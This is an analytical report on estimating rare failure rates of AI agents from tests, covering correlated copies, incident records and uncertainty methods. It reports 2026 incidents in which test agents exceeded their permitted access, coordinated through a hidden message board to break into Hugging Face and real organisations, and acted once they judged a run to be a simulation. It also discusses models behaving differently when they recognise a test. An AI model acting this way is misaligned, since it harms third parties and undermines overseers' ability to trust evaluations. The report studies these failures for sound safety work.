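An update can raise or lower the failure rate, and we can't tell which from the old version's record. Suppose a company updates its agent every month, and one update in 100 introduces a fault that causes a failure in one task in 10,000. If the company runs 10,000 tests on each update, a faulty update has a 37% chance of passing. Over a year, the chance that at least one faulty update passes is about 4%, and at ten million tasks a year it would cause about 83 failures in its first month. A longer clean record for the old version doesn't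 change these numbers. Running both versions on the same tasks and looking for differences would help, as would a record of how often past updates raised the failure rate.

### Copies that fail together

Running many copies of an agent at once produces a large number of tests quickly, but the copies share the same training, and often the same software and the same faults. Statisticians describe how strongly outcomes go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always succeed or fail together. For *n* agents with the same correlation between every pair, the number of independent agents that would measure the failure rate equally precisely is

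*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 1,200 agents and a correlation of 0.01, this gives

1,200/(1 + 1,199 × 0.01) ≈ 92

Adding more copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 100.

When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.01 between agents' failures makes joint failures much more likely. If each agent fails once in 1,000 times, then after one agent fails, the chance that any other given agent also fails is about 1.1%, eleven times the usual rate.

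The figure of 92 describes how precisely the share of failing agents measures the failure rate. The upper bound after a test with no failures depends on how failures cluster. If 1,200 independent agents all pass, the 95% upper bound is 0.25%. If all the agents copy a single outcome in one test in 100, and are otherwise independent, the correlation is 0.01 and the bound rises only to 0.27%. But the correlation is also 0.01 if no agent can fail under the conditions of one test in 20, and each agent fails 17% of the time in the other 19. In that case, a test with no failures can't rule out an average failure rate of 16% at 95% confidence. Testers therefore need to know what the agents share, as well as how strongly their results correlate.

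Dependence between failures also changes the risk at a given failure rate. At an average of one failure in ten million tasks, there is a 37% chance that ten million tasks will all go well if failures are independent. If failures come in groups of 700, that chance rises to 99.9%, but there is about a 1 in 700 chance of getting 700 failures. A test of the same size is just as unlikely to include such a group, so the measured rate will usually be too low and very occasionally far too high.

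The number 700 comes from a real case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

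The 95% interval of 55% to 61% around the 58% participation rate is too narrow, because it assumes the agents acted independently. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way, over 90% joined, and many on the board took on work that other agents had assigned. Even 92 would therefore be a generous count of independent observations. For estimating how often such attacks start, the whole episode is closer to a single observation.

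The rate also depends on the denominator. The share of agents that took part was 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 and only 1% if it launched 70,000. The 58% applies to agents that had already found the message board, most of which, according to Wijk and colleagues, had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

Separate tests can also influence each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model, in a different test run, found access material left behind by earlier agents and used it to gain further access. Testers can limit this influence by giving each batch of agents its own environment and wiping it afterwards. If they then record results by batch as well as by agent, the variation between batches shows how much dependence remains.

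### What the incidents of 2026 say about rates

Soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found something similar in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge. In ten of these runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

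The runs came from seven models, which behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Without Mythos 5, it would have been about 1%. The intervals also assume that runs are independent. But AISI traced most of the unsanctioned actions to a single line of activity, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. If the nine Mythos 5 runs count as one event, the result is two in 122, with an interval of 0.2% to 6%.

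The two figures are also not rates for ordinary use. The task was to break into systems, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. Each of these conditions probably made unsanctioned action more likely than it would be for a customer. Estimating a deployment rate would require knowing how often customers' tasks resemble this one and how much the filters help, and the 122 runs don't measure either. The runs show that the behaviour is possible, and AISI draws no stronger conclusion about its frequency.

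Earlier clean tests would have been a poor guide to these events. Suppose a previous batch of 30,000 agents had shown no break-ins. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the rate, or at most three break-ins on average in a second batch of the same size, but in July about 700 agents took part in a break-in.

OpenAI's actual record wasn't clean, though. Its report on the incident describes agents in May that left each other messages, reached the internet without permission and used other people's login credentials on Hugging Face. Under the definition used by the company in the worked example, those were failures two months before the intrusion. In late June a monitoring alert led staff to the message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Counting milder violations would have given a warning that counting only successful attacks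 on other companies would have missed. The research model that did most of the damage had also been in training while the agents could message one another, so tests of an earlier model would have been tests of a different system.

A count of zero recorded failures can be misleading. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found that six had led to break-ins at three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April, and nobody had noticed until July.

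Before the review, no failures were known, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 2.1 in 100,000. The review found six failures, a rate of 4.3 in 100,000, which is about twice that bound. The new upper bound is 8.4 in 100,000, but this assumes the failures were independent, and four of the six occurred in the same scenario. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs used the misconfigured environment that had an open connection. The failure rate among those runs may have been much higher.

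### Models that recognise a test

In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly said that the models had no internet access, and for most of each run the models treated the real companies as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the action it was considering would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. Another model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Tests can overstate how often models like these two would attack a system they know to be real. But Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, carried on even after recognising that the system was real.

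The more familiar worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

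Such scores depend on how the researchers ask. The questions that worked best for one model sometimes worked barely better than chance for another. Li and colleagues also compared six models and found that all six recognised real use more readily when Claude had written the replies than when another company's model had. About 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations came from which model had written the replies, so a comparison that ignores this can rank the models in the wrong order.

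Williams and colleagues found a starker contrast between conventional tests and real use. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the runs in every test group as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It usually cited obvious clues in its reasoning, such as exam-style questions. Conversations the researchers built from real traffic gave results close to those from real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on three measures of evaluation awareness.

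Suppose, for example, the company's agent recognises 99% of its tests and never breaks a rule when it does. Then only 100 of the 10,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no upper bound.

But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the test itself. In conventional tests of whether models follow rules, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs. If the company's agent recognised 27% of its tests and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, the bound would be 4.1 in 10,000. The estimate therefore depends much more on how often the agent acts on recognising a test than on whether it can recognise one.

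Experiments have given mixed results on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models. The effect of recognising a test probably differs between behaviours, so a developer would have to measure it for the behaviour in question.

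The company could do this by running the same tasks with and without such a note. If the agent breaks rules less often with the note, ordinary tests may understate how often it breaks them. If it breaks rules more often with the note, ordinary tests may overstate it. A failure as rare as an unauthorised login probably wouldn't occur in either group, so the company would have to compare milder violations. Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also try changing that activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model being evaluated appeared to recognise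 the evaluation.

### A clean run that lowers confidence

An assessor who suspects any of these problems can include that suspicion in the prior. A long run without failures may then lower confidence, as it eventually did for Salako and Muhammad's driverless-car monitor. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain how this happens in conservative Bayesian inference. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals *x*, but if λ is larger, failures and successes both cluster.

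In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also gives a 5% probability to positively correlated tests. The worst prior then divides the probability among three systems:

- a good one that fails once in 100,000 demands (75%);
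- a bad one that fails just over once in 10,000, independently (20%);
- a bad one with the same failure rate whose tests all have the same outcome as the first (5%).

A clean run of *n* tests has a probability of about (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ for the good system and (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ for the first bad one. For the second bad one it stays at about 99.99%, however many tests there are. Bayes' theorem gives these results:

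| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

When the first tests find no failures, they rule out an ordinary bad system, and confidence grows. But even a good system should fail about ten times in a million tests, so if a million tests find no failures, the more likely explanation is that the tests can't reveal them. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases might be too easy, or that the program judging the results might miss failures. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also show no failures.

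This decline doesn't happen if the assessor has reason to think the system may be free of faults, because such a system would pass any number of tests. If the assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults and 5% confident in positive correlation, the worst-case confidence rises towards 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or 93%. It can't go higher, because further clean tests don't distinguish a perfect system from a useless test.

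Seeing some failures can allow more confidence than seeing none. A single failure between two successes shows that the outcomes aren't all the same, and in Salako and Zhao's driverless-car example, confidence can then approach 100% as successful miles accumulate. Each failure still greatly increases the distance the cars must cover, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

The drop to 0.1% depends on the extreme assumption that the outcomes are perfectly correlated, which few assessors would believe of a million varied tests. They can reject it if they have evidence that the tests can reveal failures. As well as planting violations in its logs, the company could test a version of the agent deliberately trained to break rules. If that version also passes, the company won't learn anything about the real agent from another 100,000 clean tests of the same kind.

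## What if the argument behind a small number is wrong?

The event tree for the company's agent gave 3 unauthorised logins per billion tasks, but only on the assumption that the monitor and the filter fail independently. Every calculated risk depends on assumptions like this. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a disaster at one in a billion really gives its probability on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

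P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The first term is about one in a billion, and the second is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The probability of the disaster is then about 10,000 times the report's figure. Even if analysts refined the calculation and reduced the calculated risk to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

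The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. A flawed argument can overstate the risk as well as understate it, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher.

For the agent, the event tree implies about a 3% chance of at least one unauthorised login in ten million tasks. If the safeguards share a weakness such as the approved list, the chance is about 93%. An assessor who puts the probability of a shared weakness at 10% should therefore report about 12%. More than three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong.

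### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues base one estimate of how often papers are flawed on retractions, in which journals withdraw published papers. In a large database of medical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

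For a particular report, they recommend estimating three probabilities separately:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate|theory is adequate) × P(calculations are correct)

Each of these can fail in serious work. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when giving a drug. Ord and colleagues infer from this that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation is not unreasonable. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was over a hundred times too low because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity.

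These are well-known failures picked from a long history, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, could create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. Physicists calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument behind that figure. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

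Physicists had also argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived them. In 2005, after the American collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see that the Earth had survived even if such disasters were common. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues against the general claim that disasters nobody could survive to observe bias estimates from the historical record, so philosophers still disagree about how serious the gap was.

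Ord and colleagues considered how small the unknown probabilities would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptably safe. Suppose society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth could be no higher than about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and called for more work on these probabilities.

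### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

The answer depends heavily on P(X|not A), the number that people know least about. With a calculated risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
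| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues use the third row in their own example. None of these values follows from the flaw, because a bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. If an argument fails, we return to what we would have believed without it. For example, the corrected estimate for the American collider was lower than the earlier limit for strangelets.

Some critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to cause a disaster. Physicists had at least described ways a collider might do harm. Other agents have already broken into outside servers, so a tiny value for P(X|not A) would be hard to defend for the company's agent.

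The two unknown probabilities also have to be based on the same definition of a flaw. If every misprint counts, flaws are common, but hardly any of them affect the danger. Flaws are much rarer than retractions suggest if only errors that could hide a real danger count, and disaster is then more likely when one occurs. Someone who combines a retraction rate with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster may be mixing the two definitions and overstating the risk.

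Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that a corrected figure of one in a million is right. The average is about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's estimate. Doubts about the formula therefore don't justify going back to the original number, although this calculation simply assumes the corrected figure.

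### How a second argument helps

If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 100, the possibility of flaws adds about 1 in 100 million to the risk, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for a single argument.

A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that they would not destroy the Earth, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago, yet the Earth is still here. Third, even if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would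 also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense stars that astronomers still observe.

The benefit depends on how independent the arguments are, as with the company's two safeguards. If 1% of the flaws in one argument also undermine the other, both fail about 11 times as often as they would if they were independent. The same two physicists wrote all three black-hole arguments, so they could have made a related mistake in each. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that it is real.

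### A range of probabilities

Ord and colleagues still arrive at a single number, and to get it an assessor has to guess at least one probability with little evidence. Other researchers would rather admit that the evidence supports no single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the main way to do this, which is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions. The person updates each distribution by Bayes' theorem, and the lowest and highest probabilities in the set for an event give its range.

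The whole committee puts the chance of heads near 50% for a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses. Its members' estimates could range from 0 to 1 for a coin that nobody has tossed and that might be weighted. In a stranger example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a man pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it is hard to give an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

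Ranges can also come from precise measurements. If two events have probabilities *p* and *q* and nobody knows how they are related, the probability of both lies between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*)

The company's monitor misses 1 attempt in 100 and its filter misses 1 in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same attempt is therefore anywhere from 0 to 1 in 1,000. With 3 attempts in 10,000 tasks, the company should expect between 0 and 3 unauthorised logins in ten million tasks, and the chance of having none is between 5% and 100%. The top of this range is 100 times the estimate of 3 in a billion per task, but the range doesn't assume that the misses are independent, and it would have allowed for the problem with the shared list.

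### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, applies a related idea to AI. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The person can then give three different answers about rolling a star:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one side certainly has one, so belief is 1/6.
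- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two sides certainly lack one, so plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability**, judged from the three visible sides, is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, represents the three unseen sides. For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts divide a total of 1 among their certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), their certainty that there won't be one (*N*), and their ignorance. The probability is then

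*C*/(*C* + *N*)

Two very different states of knowledge can give the same answer:

| | Certain of catastrophe (belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert who claims almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The second expert's probability is far less stable. If new evidence moved just 0.01 from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe, the probability would jump from 25% to 79%. The 25% also depends on the formula, which leaves out ignorance. If the expert instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability would be about 50%.

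The extra numbers can help show what people disagree about. In one study, a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only about how much evidence there is against it and how much remains unknown. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups about it.

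Combining experts is harder. Suppose two of them, with independent evidence, are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the only way to have no evidence for catastrophe is for both to lack it, so the combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32

If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. A method known as Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the others:

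(0.15 × 0.20)/(0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 0.04

So the same two percentages lead to a combined belief of 32% or 4%, depending on what the experts meant by them, which is a good reason to ask. Neither calculation is right if the experts' evidence overlaps, and AI experts often read the same research. Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining evidence can give paradoxical results, and that belief and plausibility still put numbers on things nobody knows. He recommends them mainly because they make risk easier to understand and communicate.

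### Must the evidence point to one number?

A forum post from February 2026, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, makes the more radical claim that an AI catastrophe has no "canonical" probability. A probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches give roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, because routine observations of orbits keep testing the models that predict impacts. According to the post, models of AI catastrophe are not tested in this way.

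The argument relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one view divided by its probability under the other. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose two people disagree about whether very advanced AI would kill everyone, but both expect no such catastrophe before it exists. Another year without one then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so they disagree as much as before. Other news may even widen their disagreement. If a new model finds many unknown security holes in software, one person may conclude that developers are losing control, while the other expects the scare to lead to better regulation.

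Some writers define existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite record can show that humanity will never recover. Two people who each replace this definition with one they can check may therefore estimate the probabilities of different events.

The conclusion follows if the rival views predict the same observations, but many don't. Suppose one view implies a 5% risk of catastrophe every year and the other implies 0.01%. One year without a catastrophe favours the second view by a factor of only 1.05, but 20 such years favour it by 2.8 and a century by about 170. Years without a catastrophe don't count against views that place all the danger at a future threshold, though these views may still differ on how fast AI will improve or whether current models will resist correction. The forecasting tournament's resolved questions didn't test the main disagreement,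 which partly supports the post.

The post therefore shows that a lack of catastrophes can leave some disagreements unchanged, but it leaves open whether other evidence could settle them. It proposes that people who disagree should agree on warning signs, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power. They would also have to agree in advance whether each sign should raise or lower their estimates.

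### Ranges that never narrow

Replacing the single number with a range doesn't solve this problem. If the committee contains every opinion between 0 and 1, evidence changes each member's opinion, but the range stays at 0 to 1 because for every conclusion some member started with the prior that leads to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* suggests that the problem is quite general, but Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) argues that a large class of ranges avoids it.

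Suppose the company knows that its agent either never fails or is faulty and fails once in 1,000 tasks, and it puts the probability that the agent is faulty anywhere between 1% and 99%. After 10,000 clean tests, the top of that range falls to about 0.45%. But if a faulty agent fails only once in 1.3 million tasks, the same tests leave the range at almost exactly 1% to 99%. Belief inertia rules out complete ignorance as a useful starting point, but it doesn't count against narrower ranges, which shrink whenever the data can distinguish between the possibilities.

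Evidence can also widen a range. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true. Someone who knows paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. The coin lands with "true" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the chance of heads could now be anything from 0% to 100%. Defenders of ranges reply that each committee member has reasoned correctly, and that the members now disagree about the coin because they started with different opinions of the claim.

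### Ignorance as a spread-out distribution

A Bayesian can represent ignorance with precise probabilities instead of a range. The fair coin and the unknown coin both get a 50% chance of heads, but for the unknown coin the Bayesian spreads belief evenly over all possible biases. After one toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin and rises to 67% for the unknown one. This answers the objection that precise probabilities can't represent the difference between ignorance and knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this response doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the fair coin, and people disagree about whether that preference is rational.

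The Bayesian still has to choose the distribution. *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* describes a hypothetical cosmologist who is asked how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and will be shut down. He has no idea, so he spreads his belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his average is about 1 in 230, and a journalist reports the average as his prediction. About nine-tenths of that average comes from the small share of his belief on probabilities above 10%.

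The average also depends on the lowest value the cosmologist includes. If that value were 10⁻¹⁰, the average would be about 1 in 23, and if it were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the average would be about 1 in 2,300. One reader of the post replied that the cosmologist had simply chosen a bad prior. The criticism is fair, but it confirms that a spread-out distribution doesn't remove the need for evidence. The distribution can show how unsure someone is, but the average used to make a decision may still depend on an arbitrary choice.

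### Deciding with a range

The company also has to decide how to act on a range. Its two assessors put the chance of an unauthorised login at 0.1% and 25%. With $10 million to gain from the release and $1 billion to lose from a break-in, the expected result is a profit of $9 million at the lower figure and a loss of $240 million at the higher one. A rule that considers only the worst case, as conservative Bayesian inference does, forbids the release. A more permissive rule allows any choice that is best for at least one probability in the range, so the company could either release the agent or hold it back.

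Elga argued that such permissiveness is irrational. In a version of his example, someone is offered two bets, one after the other, on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The expected value of each bet lies between −$10 and $15, so a permissive rule may let the person refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. Elga acknowledged that other philosophers had found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both, but critics say the rule gives odd advice in other cases.

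The objection is right that a range needs a decision rule, and that the rule can matter as much as the range. But it doesn't follow that a single number would be better founded, since the company would have to choose how to average the two assessors' estimates. Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. If a break-in would cost only $30 million, the release would be worthwhile at any probability below 33%, so the company could go ahead on either assessor's estimate.

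## Should knowledge of the failure process decide the method?

Different methods have given the company very different answers about its ten million tasks, and somebody has to decide which to rely on. The clean test record can't rule out 3,000 unauthorised logins. The event tree, which includes two safeguards, gives about a 3% chance of at least one, and the two assessors put that chance at 0.1% and 25%.

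Assessors often choose a method by how rare the failures are, counting them if they are frequent and using Bayesian methods or expert judgement if they are rare. The philosopher John Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that which inferences are sound depends on facts about the subject. For the agent, these would be facts about how its failures come about. Others think that a single method, Bayesian or frequentist, is right for every problem, and that such facts only affect what goes into it.

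### Choosing by rarity

Delseny and colleagues report a rule for choosing a method from earlier work on safety assessment. Assessors should prefer a frequentist estimate for events that are likely to occur, because it is objective. They can't use one for rare and severe events, so the probability has to express what the analyst knows and believes. Analysts of AI risk have mostly worked this way. In a 2020 review, Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source that discussed AI.

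Counting reveals little about very rare failures, as the rule assumes. But the company doesn't know how rare its agent's failures are. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be 2 in 10,000 or one in a billion, so the company would need to know the rate before it could choose a method for estimating it.

Knowing the rate wouldn't settle the choice either. Imagine three systems that each fail once in a million demands on average:

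- A simple safety switch fails at random. Three million clean demands would support a 95% upper bound of one in a million, and at ten milliseconds each they would take about eight hours.
- A program makes all its mistakes on 29 February. Three million clean demands on other days reveal nothing about them, but an engineer could find the fault by reading the code.
- An agent breaks rules only when it believes nobody is testing it. No number of tests that it recognises would help.

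Certification practice already takes account of such differences. According to Delseny and colleagues, ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, separates random errors from systematic ones. Random hardware errors occur unpredictably and follow a probability distribution. A systematic error has a definite cause, which engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the system. The standard covers both kinds for hardware but only systematic errors for software. Engineers therefore estimate a failure rate for a chip, but for software they control the development process, however rare the failures may be. Delseny and colleagues argue that machine learning is subject to both kinds of error, so the existing software standards don't fit it.

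### Ranking the methods

Beard and colleagues compared methods for estimating existential risk on four criteria: how well a method uses the available evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful the results are for policy. These are some of their ratings:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
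| Extrapolation and simple models | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | high | high | very low | high |
| Averaging a survey of opinions | medium | low | medium | low |
| Delphi and similar methods | medium to high | medium | low | medium |

They find no single best method. They note that researchers usually choose a method according to the threat they study, and accept that this makes sense when the threat has a historical record or an existing model. But they think most of the methods could apply far more widely, and that the choice should depend more on a team's resources and how the results will be used.

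Resources and purpose determine which methods a team can carry out, but they don't make the result correct. In one of the review's own examples, two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. The groups' answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. If both inputs contributed equally to the gap, the groups disagreed about each by a factor of more than 3,000. Rating the method can't settle a disagreement about inputs, but better knowledge of how infections escape from laboratories might.

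### Norton's material theory

Chemists can measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and conclude that all bismuth melts at 271°C. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. Yet both inferences have the same form: some A's are B's, so all A's are B's. Norton's explanation is that samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. He concludes that every inference beyond the evidence depends on facts about its subject matter, and that no rule for making such inferences holds everywhere.

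Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform things cannot save it, because the rule then becomes either circular or no longer general. It is circular if "uniform" just means "of the kind for which the rule works". Otherwise, someone has to state particular facts about elements and waxes. Even those facts have exceptions, since some elements, such as sulphur, take several forms with different melting points.

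On this view, the company should ask whether its test tasks are more like samples of bismuth, which all melt at the same temperature, or samples of wax, which don't. The rule of three applies to 10,000 tasks without a failure if the agent starts each task afresh, the testers drew the tasks at random from real work, and the agent behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. If any of these conditions fails, the calculation may be worthless.

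Norton sees a practical advantage in moving the risk of error from a rule to a fact, because people can investigate the fact. They can find out whether bismuth is an element, but it is hard to say how reliable "some, therefore all" is in general. Similarly, the company can check whether its agent carries passwords from one task to the next, even though it can't test the rule of three in the abstract.

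### Where do the supporting facts come from?

Norton's theory has an obvious difficulty. If every inference needs a supporting fact, and people learned that fact by another inference, then the second inference needs a supporting fact too, and so on. This resembles the problem of induction, usually credited to David Hume: any rule for learning from experience seems to need another such rule to justify it.

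Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, answers that his chain of facts is ordinary science. We trust that all bismuth melts at the same temperature because samples of an element have uniform properties, and we believe that because physicists and chemists have found that each element consists of atoms of the same type. Further scientific findings support each fact in the chain, and nobody has shown that the chain must end in a way that undermines the inference. Someone who instead justifies one general rule by another soon needs rules about rules about rules, which no scientist uses.

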